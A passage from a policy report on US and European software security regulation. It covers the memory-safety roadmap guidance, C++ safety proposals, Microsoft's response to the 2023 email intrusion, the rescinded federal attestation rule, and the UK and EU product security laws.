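Companies still had a reason to worry. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, called the guide controversial and reported that stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for software liability. Presumably, a maker would find it harder to defend itself by saying it followed normal industry practice if two federal agencies had described that practice as dangerous. This would have given the roadmaps some force without new regulation, but only if a court or legislature had taken up the guide.

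### A milder guide in June 2025

By the time CISA and the NSA issued their joint guide in June 2025, the leaders of the secure by design program had left. According to Slashdot's *New NSA/CISA Report Again Urges the Use of Memory-Safe Programming Language*, which reposts an article from The Register, the agencies still concluded that memory-safe languages offer the most comprehensive protection against memory safety vulnerabilities and encouraged organizations to define roadmaps. But they also wrote that the languages "are not a panacea".

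The guidance changed mainly in what it asked of software makers. NSA (2025) urged organizations to consider whether a memory-safe language was practical for them, and noted that adopting one does not require a complete rewrite. The guide also covers ways to make C and C++ safer where switching is not feasible. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes a passage about recognizing where the older languages "remain practical necessities". The NSA's announcement did not mention the January date, which was then six months away.

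| Date of guidance | Existing C and C++ products | New code | Deadline for a roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Publish a roadmap to eliminate memory safety vulnerabilities | Publish a date after which all of it will be memory-safe | None |
| October 2024 | Having no roadmap by the deadline is "dangerous" | Starting a product line in C or C++ is "dangerous" if an alternative is readily available | January 1, 2026 |
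| January 2025 | Having no roadmap is "dangerous" | Same warning, with explicit advice to use memory-safe languages for new product lines | End of 2025 |
| June 2025 | Migrate gradually, or make the old code safer | Use memory-safe languages where practical | None in the NSA's announcement |

The milder guide was probably more useful to an engineer. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) reports that Daniel Aranki of the University of California, Berkeley, also recommended rewriting old code gradually. Stuart Madnick of MIT said that worries about speed had faded for many programs as computers became faster and cheaper, but that C and C++ might keep an advantage in some defense technology and in compute-intensive programs, such as some AI models. However, a software maker looking for an excuse could find one more easily in this guide than in the earlier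 ones, because it lets each company judge what is practical.

### What happened at the deadline

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of the software makers that released a memory safety roadmap by the January 2026 deadline, so any claim that the industry complied with the request or ignored it is a guess.

Among the large makers, Google's thinking is the easiest to follow in public. Fozi reports that in 2024 the company said it had hundreds of millions of lines of C++ and that rewriting all of it would likely remain impractical. Google (2025) said it was investing in several ways of achieving memory safety and called for an industry standard to measure them. These statements cover much of what a customer would want to know about Google's strategy, but Google did not present them as a roadmap of the kind the agencies described. Whether they count as one depends on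 how strictly one applies the list of six elements. CISA's progress page for the pledge doesn't help much, because it was never meant to collect roadmaps.

A proper tally would need a list of the products the request covered, which are those that contain C or C++, serve critical infrastructure and will have support into 2030. No public register has this information. CISA could measure open-source projects because anyone can read their code, but it acknowledged that proprietary software would require different techniques. A researcher might have to ask each maker, or start with the suppliers to one sector, such as hospitals or water utilities, though the result would apply only to that sector.

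The researcher would also need a rule for what counts as a roadmap. A plan with a named executive, a date for new code and a list of priority components should score higher than a blog post in favor of Rust. Grading each plan on the six elements would be fairer than a yes or no. Saving a dated copy of each plan would also help, since a company can quietly move a milestone on its own website.

Even a complete collection of plans would show only what software makers promised. To test whether they kept those promises, someone would have to check a year or two later how much new code was memory-safe and whether the share of CVEs with memory-related root causes had fallen. *The Memory Safety Continuum*, from the industry foundation OpenSSF, which works on open-source security, could help assess the code itself. It grades projects in stages, and even within memory-safe languages it distinguishes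 developers who check their own code and dependencies with automated tools from those who do less.

### The C++ community's case

The campaign's best-known critic is Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++. In December 2022, a month after the NSA's first guidance, Stroustrup objected in a paper to the international C++ standards committee that officials treat "C/C++" as one language and ignore decades of improvement. A modern C++ programmer can use containers that know their own length and objects that free their memory automatically, so the overflow in the ALEXANDRA example is avoidable. Stroustrup also argued that memory safety is only one of many kinds of safety, and that a language with better memory safety may be worse for a particular job. After the White House published a report on memory safety in February 2024, Stroustrup again complained that officials seemed unaware of what contemporary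 C++ could do.

Herb Sutter, who chaired the C++ committee for many years, argued in 2024 that the language did not need to eliminate every memory safety vulnerability to be worth keeping. If an update to C++ prevented the great majority of them and worked with existing code, companies could apply it to billions of lines that nobody will ever translate into another language. That might do more good overall than a perfect language used only in new projects.

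This is a serious argument, because old code is the most expensive to move to a new language. The claim about modern C++ is weaker, because compilers still accept the old, dangerous features by default, and good style works only if every programmer on a large team follows it. Chromium's developers are skilled and well funded, yet around 70 percent of their severe bugs were memory safety problems.

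Stroustrup's answer to that difficulty is profiles, which are named sets of guarantees that a programmer switches on for a piece of code. Under a bounds profile, for example, the compiler would reject risky arithmetic on memory addresses and add a length check wherever the program looks up an item by position. Most existing code could stay as it is, and a team could turn on one profile at a time and fix whatever the compiler rejected.

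Use after free is harder to prevent this way. When a C++ function receives the address of some data, its declaration usually does not show whether the function will keep that address after the data is gone. A compiler that checks one function at a time must either miss some of these errors or reject a lot of correct code. Sean Baxter, a compiler developer, raised this objection and, with Christian Mazakas, proposed an alternative called Safe C++ in September 2024. It would bring Rust's ownership and borrowing rules into C++. Programmers would mark functions as safe, use a new kind of reference and, where necessary, state how long the data it refers to must last. Baxter had built a working compiler to demonstrate the proposal.

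Safe C++ offered a much stronger guarantee, but adopting it would take nearly as much work as adopting a new language. Old code would not get the guarantee until someone rewrote it, and safe code would need a second standard library. Its advantage over Rust was that old and new code could work together more easily.

In an informal poll in November 2024, more committee members favored working on profiles than on Safe C++. The committee also endorsed design principles that discouraged annotations that spread from each function to the functions it calls, which Safe C++ relied on. Baxter stopped pursuing the proposal in 2025. Early that year, Stroustrup urged members to act quickly, saying C++ was under serious attack, but profiles were not ready for C++26, the 2026 edition of the standard, so the committee chose to develop them in a separate document.

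C++26 does contain smaller improvements, including a hardened version of the standard library that checks bounds in common containers. It also makes reading a variable that the program never set less dangerous. A software maker can stop many overflows in existing code by turning on the hardened library, without changing languages. But C++26 has no general protection against use after free, which accounted for half of Chromium's severe memory safety bugs.

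### Whether the agencies should have asked for an outcome

Many critics, in the C++ community and elsewhere, think the agencies should have prescribed a result and let software makers choose how to reach it, instead of prescribing memory-safe languages. Google's proposed standard would take that approach by defining security properties, such as freedom from out-of-bounds access and use after free, and setting measurable levels of assurance without favoring a technology. The extended version of *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* identifies four kinds of technology that could help: memory-safe languages, protection by hardware or software, formal methods (such as mathematical proofs about code), and compartments that keep a flaw in one part of a program from spreading.

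The choice matters because hardware protection can catch some memory errors in old C code and is far less of a burden than a rewrite. With Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, the processor tags each block of memory when the program reserves it, and any later access must carry the same tag. An overflow into a neighboring block with a different tag raises an error. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite Arm's estimate of 1 to 2 percent overhead. However, a wrong tag can match by chance because there are only a few possible tags, and customers need devices with the right chips. CHERI, a more ambitious design that builds stricter memory protection into the processor, had attracted £70 million from the British government and £117 million from industry, but in 2023 it was still moving from research to products.

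The agencies were less rigid than the objection implies. Before the roadmap guide came out, Lord wrote that the right mix of languages, hardware and other defenses might differ even between two products from one company. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI accepted either a memory-safe language or hardware that prevents memory safety vulnerabilities. The objection is stronger against the January 2025 revision, which dropped the hardware option from the recommended action and told manufacturers to develop new product lines in memory-safe languages. The revision kept hardware and compiler controls only in the note, as short-term protection for old code.

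A large advantage of asking makers to use a particular tool, such as a memory-safe language, is that people can check whether they did. A maker can state which language it used, and an auditor with access to the source code can confirm it in an afternoon. It is harder to confirm that ten million lines of C++ contain no way to read freed memory. An outcome standard would need agreed tests and someone to run them, and neither existed in 2023.

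Using a memory-safe language doesn't guarantee memory safety, because developers can bypass the language's rules. Amazon Web Services told the government that developers do this fairly commonly in Rust, and often with good reason. Asking for a memory-safe language was still a reasonable shortcut for new products, whose developers can most easily choose a different language. For existing products, the agencies set a deadline for publishing a plan, not for adopting a tool or achieving an outcome. A manufacturer could have met that deadline while leaving all of its C++ in place for years.

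## Public criticism of Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion

CISA addressed the pledge and the request for roadmaps to the whole industry and did not name any company that had fallen short. But in April 2024, another government body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, published a report that blamed Microsoft for an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email. Ten weeks later, Microsoft tied its executives' bonuses to security. Few software makers have faced as much public pressure, so the case is a good test of what criticism of a single firm can achieve.

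### The stolen key

When someone signs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user. The service signs each token with a secret key, and its mail servers check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes.

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged authentication tokens with a key that the company had created in 2016 and should have retired. Microsoft had made the key for consumer accounts, but the forged tokens also worked on the accounts of companies and government agencies. The intruders reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024). The victims included senior officials at the State and Commerce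 departments and a member of Congress. The committee's chair, Mark Green, said at a June 2024 hearing that the group had taken tens of thousands of government emails, according to Miller's transcript, *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls* (2024).

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, after noticing strange activity in its audit logs, which record who opened which mailbox and when. CISA later confirmed that Microsoft had not been giving the crucial log to every customer. An agency on a cheaper plan might not have noticed that anyone was reading its mail.

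Microsoft struggled to explain how the group got the key. In September 2023, it said that a signing system had crashed in 2021 and the saved copy of its memory had exposed the key, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*. The company later stopped believing this but took six months to correct its public account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee that only a hypothesis had changed, and that the change gave no one information they could act on. The theft was still unexplained at the time of the hearing.

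### What the board concluded

The Department of Homeland Security had set up the board in 2022 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board's members came from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated.

The board found that the intrusion was "preventable and never should have occurred". Security researchers had tracked the group for about 20 years and knew that it tried to steal signing keys, so cloud providers had had reason to expect such an attack for a decade. The board also found that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, so Microsoft could not defend its security as normal industry practice.

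The board's broadest conclusion was that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Culture is hard to check from outside, but most of the report's 25 recommendations were more specific. Four applied to Microsoft alone and 12 to all cloud providers.

### What Microsoft did

Microsoft made its first concession before the board began its review. In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised customers on its standard plan more than 30 types of log data that had previously required the premium plan. The company also extended the time it kept these logs from 90 days to 180. Federal agencies began receiving the new logs in February 2024 after a six-month pilot. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* reports that by late 2024 Microsoft said it had finished the work.

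In November 2023, Microsoft launched a wider program, the Secure Future Initiative. Its *A new world of security* (2023) promised to keep signing keys in special hardware, switch on multi-factor authentication by default for more customers, and halve the time needed to fix flaws in Microsoft's cloud services. Two months later, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into senior employees' email. The hackers first got in through an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication.

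Microsoft announced an expansion of the initiative in May 2024, after the board's report. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that delayed new features. Bill Gates had given much the same instruction in 2002, and the board found that Microsoft had since drifted away from it. Later in May, the company announced Recall, a feature that regularly saves pictures of a user's screen. Microsoft made significant changes to Recall in June, after security and privacy experts objected.

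In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) said the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. If each costs $200,000 a year, that would come to $6.8 billion a year. But the engineer count is Microsoft's own, and it includes time that existing staff moved over from other work, some of which they might have spent on security anyway. Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers that year and planned another 800 positions.

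The day before Smith testified, Microsoft's board decided that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of top executives' bonuses. All employees would also have to discuss their security work in their regular reviews. That autumn, Fortune (2024) reported that Nadella had asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million. The request was a public admission of responsibility, but his total pay for the year still exceeded $79 million, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, so the cut was only about 6 percent of what he would otherwise have received.

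### Effort, practices and results

Microsoft has reported a great deal about the initiative. Measures of inputs, such as staff and training, show the resources the company committed, measures of practices show what it changed, and measures of outcomes show whether customers suffered fewer or smaller intrusions.

| Reported measure | Type | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers | Input | Microsoft accepted a large cost, if its count is right |
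| Security in bonuses and staff reviews | Input | Employees have a personal reason to care about security |
| Signing keys kept in special hardware and replaced automatically | Practice | A repeat of the 2023 theft should be harder |
| 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive customer accounts removed | Practice | Attackers have fewer forgotten ways in |
| More log data on the standard plan | Practice | More customers can spot an intruder themselves |

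The figures for apps and accounts come from Microsoft's September 2024 progress report, and they don't show how many unused apps and accounts remained. The company's November 2025 report was more helpful because it gave percentages. Microsoft had moved 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for Entra, its identity service for organizations, to hardware that isolates them from other software. It also required phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for 99.6 percent of its employees and devices.

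The practices are better evidence than the inputs because they address known steps in the attacks. Storm-0558 used an old signing key, and the Russian group used a neglected account. But outsiders can confirm only some of the changes. Customers can look for the new logs in their own accounts, but they have to take Microsoft's word for where the signing keys are. Microsoft hired an outside assessor, who reports to Nadella and the committee that sets executives' pay, not to customers. When Easterly, then CISA's director, praised the initiative, she cited Microsoft's own progress report as her evidence.

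Outcomes are the hardest to measure. Large intrusions are rare, and attackers choose when to attempt them, so a year without a reported one may mean only that nobody tried or that nobody noticed. One useful measure would be how often Microsoft detects an intrusion before its customers do, since the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized it for relying on a customer to detect the 2023 intrusion.

### The SharePoint attacks and later incidents

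In July 2025, attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organizations use to store and share documents. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dated the first attempts to as early as July 7. It identified two Chinese state groups and a third China-based group that was installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The attackers stole cryptographic keys from the servers, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well as install the patch.

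Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 300 confirmed victims, including the agency that manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile, though there was no evidence that the hackers had reached classified information. SecurityWeek collected reports of intrusions at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

These attacks are mixed evidence about the initiative. The flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, while much of Microsoft's reported progress concerned its cloud services and its own accounts. The Energy Department said it suffered little damage because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud. But the initiative had also promised more thorough fixes, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), hackers soon found ways around the patch Microsoft had released earlier in July, which forced the company to issue another.

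Neither the email intrusion nor the SharePoint attacks depended on a memory safety vulnerability. The SharePoint flaws were in code that runs on Microsoft's .NET platform, whose main language, C#, is memory-safe. Critics faulted Microsoft for how it handled keys, accounts and patches, so its response is only indirect evidence of whether similar criticism would make a company replace its C++ code.

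*Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a November 2026 breach of Entra that exposed data about customers' accounts and administrators' emails, which could help attackers write convincing phishing messages. Protecting identities was one of the initiative's central aims, so this breach is more relevant to its success than the SharePoint attacks. The same month, Microsoft fixed 1,094 flaws in one batch (Kovacs, 2026, *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft*). The number may partly reflect better searching, but attackers were already using one of the flaws, in Outlook.

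Microsoft was still vulnerable three years after the initiative began. Without it, there might have been more intrusions or worse ones, but no public evidence settles the question.

### Why Microsoft changed

Microsoft launched the initiative five months before the board's report came out, and Smith said that the work began in the summer of 2023, after the company studied its failures in the email intrusion. This suggests that Microsoft would have done much of the technical work without the report. However, the government had announced the board's review in August 2023, so Microsoft knew at the launch that a critical report might follow.

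Microsoft's explanation of the problem also changed. At the launch, the company stressed the growing skill of attackers and mentioned the intrusion into its own services only in passing. By June 2024, Smith was accepting responsibility for every failing the review board had identified. The changes to pay and staff reviews came after the report, and the timing of the directors' vote strongly suggests that the hearing had some influence.

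Government customers have the best claim to credit for the free logs. They had been asking for better security at no extra charge since at least 2021, following the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers stole data from several federal agencies. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that a congressman asked Smith in February 2021 whether Microsoft treated basic security as a "profit center". Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from its philanthropy, was designed to earn a return. Microsoft then offered agencies a one-year free trial of better logs.

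Later in 2021, the White House asked Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in the licenses that agencies already had. The company refused to do so permanently and instead offered free upgrades for a limited time, with consultants to install them. Former salespeople told ProPublica that the aim was to make the tools too troublesome to remove. When the trial ended, many agencies started paying for the upgraded licenses, which cost nearly 60 percent more at retail. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request and that agencies remained free to use other suppliers.

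Two years of pressure from Microsoft's largest customers had produced free trials and more sales. Microsoft made the logs permanently free only after the 2023 intrusion, when critics attacked it for charging for data that could have revealed the hackers, as SC Media's *Microsoft finally expands free logging to all federal clients* recounts. Easterly said at the time that CISA had worked with the company on the change for over a year. Because of those negotiations, Microsoft had a specific request to agree to, and the scandal probably made it too embarrassing to refuse.

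The government's threat to buy elsewhere was never very credible. At the hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said Microsoft supplied an estimated 85 percent of the federal government's productivity software. In September 2025, two months after the SharePoint attacks, the government's central purchasing agency announced a new government-wide agreement with the company. Nadella said it would save taxpayers more than $3 billion in its first year (GSA 2025).

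A company's fear of losing a government contract can make its products less safe. ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineer had warned for years about the weakness that Russian hackers later exploited in the SolarWinds attack. Product managers dismissed the warnings because they worried that the company would lose a large federal contract if it admitted the problem. The board's investigation eased this version of the lemons problem by publishing some facts that customers could not have learned themselves.

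### The end of the board

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and internet networks. As of December 2026, no replacement appears to have begun work.

The removal of the Cyber Safety Review Board left nobody of similar standing to check whether Microsoft had carried out the 16 recommendations that applied to it. Congress can still call the company's executives to testify, but a committee hearing is a poor way to find out how a company stores its keys. The board was based on a presidential order, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which is established by law and has a permanent staff who track what happens to its recommendations. Congress never passed the Biden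 administration's proposed legislation to give the Cyber Safety Review Board the power to demand evidence.

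## US purchasing conditions withdrawn, European law taking effect

The US government could not easily replace Microsoft, so it had little leverage over the company. It had more leverage over software makers as a group, because most of them want federal customers. From 2021, officials tried to use this leverage by requiring companies that sold software to the government to sign a statement about secure development, called an attestation. The requirement was in full force for about 16 months before the next administration withdrew it in January 2026. During the same years, Britain and the European Union passed product security laws with large fines, and both laws remain in force.

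### From an executive order to a form

The idea came out of the SolarWinds attack. Russian hackers had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build its software from source code, so their malicious code reached customers inside an ordinary update. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify practices that would protect software during development, and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to make agencies comply with them.

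NIST's Secure Software Development Framework lists practices such as protecting the computers on which software is built and checking for flaws before release, and leaves software makers to decide how to carry them out. Allan Friedman, a former CISA adviser, later called the framework "a solid tool" that was "not designed for compliance or measurement", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

On September 14, 2022, OMB director Shalanda Young made the catalog a purchasing condition. Her memorandum, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain through Secure Software Development Practices* (Young, 2022), known as M-22-18, told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to following the government's chosen practices. The rule covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and devices containing software, if they were developed or had a major new version released after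 the memorandum's date. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for the rest.

On June 9, 2023, two days before the first deadline, OMB postponed both deadlines. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16; Young, 2023) gave agencies three months to collect attestations for critical software and six months for all other software, counted from the approval of a standard form that CISA was still drafting. It also narrowed the rule. Agencies no longer needed attestations for free public software such as web browsers, because a customer who pays nothing cannot negotiate. They also didn't need separate attestations for third-party components in a product; the product's maker had to manage the risks from those components.

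The White House approved the form in March 2024, so the new deadlines fell in June and September of that year, more than three years after the executive order.

### What a supplier signed

The signer of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) stated that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

- building software in protected environments, with separation between them, monitoring, multi-factor authentication and encryption of sensitive data
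- making a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable
- keeping records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible"
- checking for vulnerabilities before each release, having a policy for dealing with them, and running a program through which outsiders can report flaws

These practices would have made another SolarWinds attack harder, but none of them concerns the choice of programming language. A company could truthfully sign the attestation for a product written entirely in C. The attestation rule therefore provides evidence about whether purchasing conditions can spread moderately expensive practices, but little evidence about the cost of rewriting code.

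The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the attestation form. Earlier drafts had accepted only the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form* lists this change among several made late in the process, some of which matched requests from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. A signature also covered future versions of the product, and the company promised to notify its agency customers if it stopped following the practices in the form.

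A supplier could submit a report from a government-approved outside assessor instead of signing. Agencies had to keep those reports from being posted publicly, so other customers could not learn from them.

A company that could not attest to a practice had to identify it, explain what it was doing to limit the risk, and submit a plan with milestones for closing the gap. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension. Otherwise the agency had to stop using the software, a more severe consequence than any faced by signers of the Secure by Design pledge. OMB could also grant temporary waivers in exceptional circumstances, and an agency that relied on a product for its daily work had a strong reason to find the maker's plan satisfactory.

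A willfully false statement on the form could be a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, which carries up to five years in prison. A company that knowingly used a false attestation to get paid might also face a civil suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House before joining the Institute for Security and Technology, told Cybersecurity Dive that the attestation requirement was a "backstop" that made it easier to bring a claim against a vendor. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis thought fear of liability was "the real burden" on suppliers.

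If Lewis is right, the form may have done some good even though nobody routinely checked it, because an executive who is afraid of making a false statement will ask the engineers whether it is true. But the words "to the best of my knowledge" also protected executives who asked few questions.

### Whether attestation changed what companies did

Nobody appears to have published data on whether suppliers changed their practices in order to sign the form. OMB was supposed to start collecting some relevant figures by June 2024, including how many products at each agency fell short of the requirements and how many extensions and waivers were in place. Those figures would at least have shown how many suppliers found the form hard to sign truthfully, but they do not appear to be public either.

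Steve Lipner, executive director of SAFECode, an industry nonprofit that promotes secure development, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* after the rule's withdrawal that SAFECode had not found attestation "especially burdensome". He argued that any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements of NIST's framework and would produce the evidence in its normal work. SAFECode's main concern was that OMB had required only a subset of the framework.

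Lipner had little reason to understate the burden on software companies, so this is good evidence that it was light for mature ones. It also suggests that the form changed little at those companies, since they were attesting to what they already did. Any improvement would have to come from less mature suppliers, for whom the paperwork would be a small part of the work. CISA's estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per form covered reading the instructions, gathering information and completing the form, but not securing a build system for the first time.

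Agencies also applied the rule unevenly. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies followed up with their own questions, and that some asked companies to attest to products "well past their end of life", which the companies could not do. CISA had built an online repository so that a supplier could file once for all agencies, and NASA told buyers that agencies had to put attestations there. The Department of Transportation told its suppliers to send the form elsewhere instead of filing it in the repository. It may have intended to upload the forms itself, but a company selling to several agencies still had several procedures to follow.

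In Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (January 2025), President Biden wrote that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software". He named no companies and gave no numbers.

### The checks that never started

Biden signed that order on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. It would have moved the attestation requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, and added checks.

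Suppliers would send CISA machine-readable attestations, some supporting evidence and a list of their agency customers. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and continually test a sample against the evidence. If an attestation failed, the supplier could respond. The National Cyber Director, the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity, would then publish the results, naming the company and software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

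This plan addressed several weaknesses of the pledge. An agency would check the claims, customers would see the results, and a company that failed could face legal action. Private buyers would have benefited too, because most software that agencies buy is also sold commercially. But the checks would have been shallow, because CISA would have reviewed "high-level artifacts" submitted by the supplier, which might show that the supplier ran a scanning tool but not whether it acted on the findings. CISA was also about to lose many of the people who could have done the checks.

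Biden gave officials 30 days to recommend contract language, and gave the council that maintains the purchasing rulebook another 120 days to review it and start amending the rules. That schedule ran until mid-June. On June 6, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which deleted the contract rule and the checks before any supplier had to do anything.

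An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), accused the Biden administration of trying to "sneak" distracting issues into cybersecurity policy days before leaving office. It also objected to micromanaging technical decisions that, in its view, departments could handle better themselves.

Trump kept some purchasing conditions. The June order directed officials to require, by January 4, 2027, that consumer internet-connected devices sold to the government carry a security label, the US Cyber Trust Mark. It also kept NIST's work updating the development framework, but dropped Biden's instruction to add the updated practices to the attestation requirement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the original attestation requirement, with its CISA form, still stood.

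### The January 2026 rescission

It stood for another seven months, until OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded both of Young's memoranda on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, Vought wrote that they had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Kovacs quotes a further reason in *White House Scraps 'Burdensome' Software Security Rules*, that there is "no universal, one-size-fits-all method" of making sure software is safe.

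| Measure | Before January 23, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation from each supplier | Agencies had to obtain one | Each agency decides |
| CISA's standard form | Available for all agencies | Optional, and agencies may write their own |
| Software bill of materials (component list) | Agencies could require one | Still optional |
| Equivalent list for hardware | Not part of the rule | Optional |
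| Complete inventory of software and hardware | Required | Still required |
| Agency policies for checking software and hardware security | Built around attestation | Required, but the agency chooses the method |

The rescission left Executive Order 14028 in place, but it removed the instruction that had given the order its practical force over suppliers.

"Unproven" was a fair description, given the lack of evidence that attestation had improved anything, but the sample checks that Trump canceled in June 2025 were the government's main plan for producing such evidence. Whether the rule was "burdensome" depends on the company. Leiserson answered the charge by saying that the form "takes roughly three hours to complete", and a company with one product and one agency customer might fill in only one. A large vendor also had to deal with each agency's variations. Schwartz said the form was still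 a substantial paperwork effort for vendors with many products and versions, and Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance said it had diverted resources from managing real risks.

Some security professionals thought attestations were the wrong kind of evidence. One commenter in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* complained of "compliance-by-paperwork" and wanted agencies to rely on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a product. An agency learns more from a good penetration test than from a signature. But Vought did not require agencies to commission such tests, and small agencies may lack the money and staff for them. Friedman wrote that the common form was partly for small agencies, which could not design their own approach to risk.

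Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the rescission for moving away from "prescriptive mandates" but urged the White House to prevent a patchwork of agency rules that would cost suppliers more. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) noted that the form had been one of the few standard cybersecurity requirements for contractors across all agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reported that some agencies had already modified the form, and advised vendors to expect requests for it to continue for now. A former Biden official told CyberScoop that the rescission was the administration's "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

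*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government was close to completing other rules that would require federal contractors to meet NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. But the Pentagon halted the next phase of its own contractor program. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to companies' trouble meeting the existing standards. Both programs cover how contractors protect sensitive information, and neither would require software makers to change how they write their products.

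### Britain bans default passwords

Britain has made one of the pledge's goals law. Since April 29, 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has barred makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as cameras and smart speakers, from giving every unit the same password or one that is easy to guess. The act also applies to importers and distributors (Arnold & Porter, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, 2024), so a foreign maker cannot avoid it by selling through a British company.

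According to *Regulations*, the government's guidance on the law, makers must also publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which a product will get security updates. The update rule does not require a particular length, but it lets buyers compare a camera that will get one year of updates with one that will get five, which directly addresses a small part of the lemons problem.

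The British system relies on suppliers' own declarations almost as much as the American one did. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that each product must come with a statement of compliance and that no outside body has to test it. But Britain gave a regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the power to order a company to fix a violation, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum fine for a serious violation is £10 million or 4 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The ban on default passwords is also much easier to check than a claim about a company's internal development process, because anyone who buys a device can see whether it has one.

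Schneier (2024), in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*, noted that California passed a similar ban in 2018, which took effect in 2020. He expected such laws to help people elsewhere, because manufacturers are unlikely to make one version of a device for regulated markets and another for the rest. This is plausible for default passwords, which a maker can eliminate by printing a unique password on each device or having the customer choose one during setup. The British law shows that a government can make a cheap practice mandatory, but so far there is little public evidence of how thoroughly makers have complied.

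### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. The European Commission proposed it on September 15, 2022, the day after OMB issued M-22-18, and it became law in late 2024. It covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. The Act covers cloud services mainly where a product needs them to work.

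Most of the duties start on December 11, 2027. A maker must then assess a product's security risks and design it accordingly. The product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. The maker must also keep a list of the product's components, test the product regularly, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

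Most makers can assess their own products but must keep technical documentation that authorities can demand. An outside body must assess some important products, such as firewalls. The maximum fine for violating the main duties is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may worry a smaller company more than a fine.

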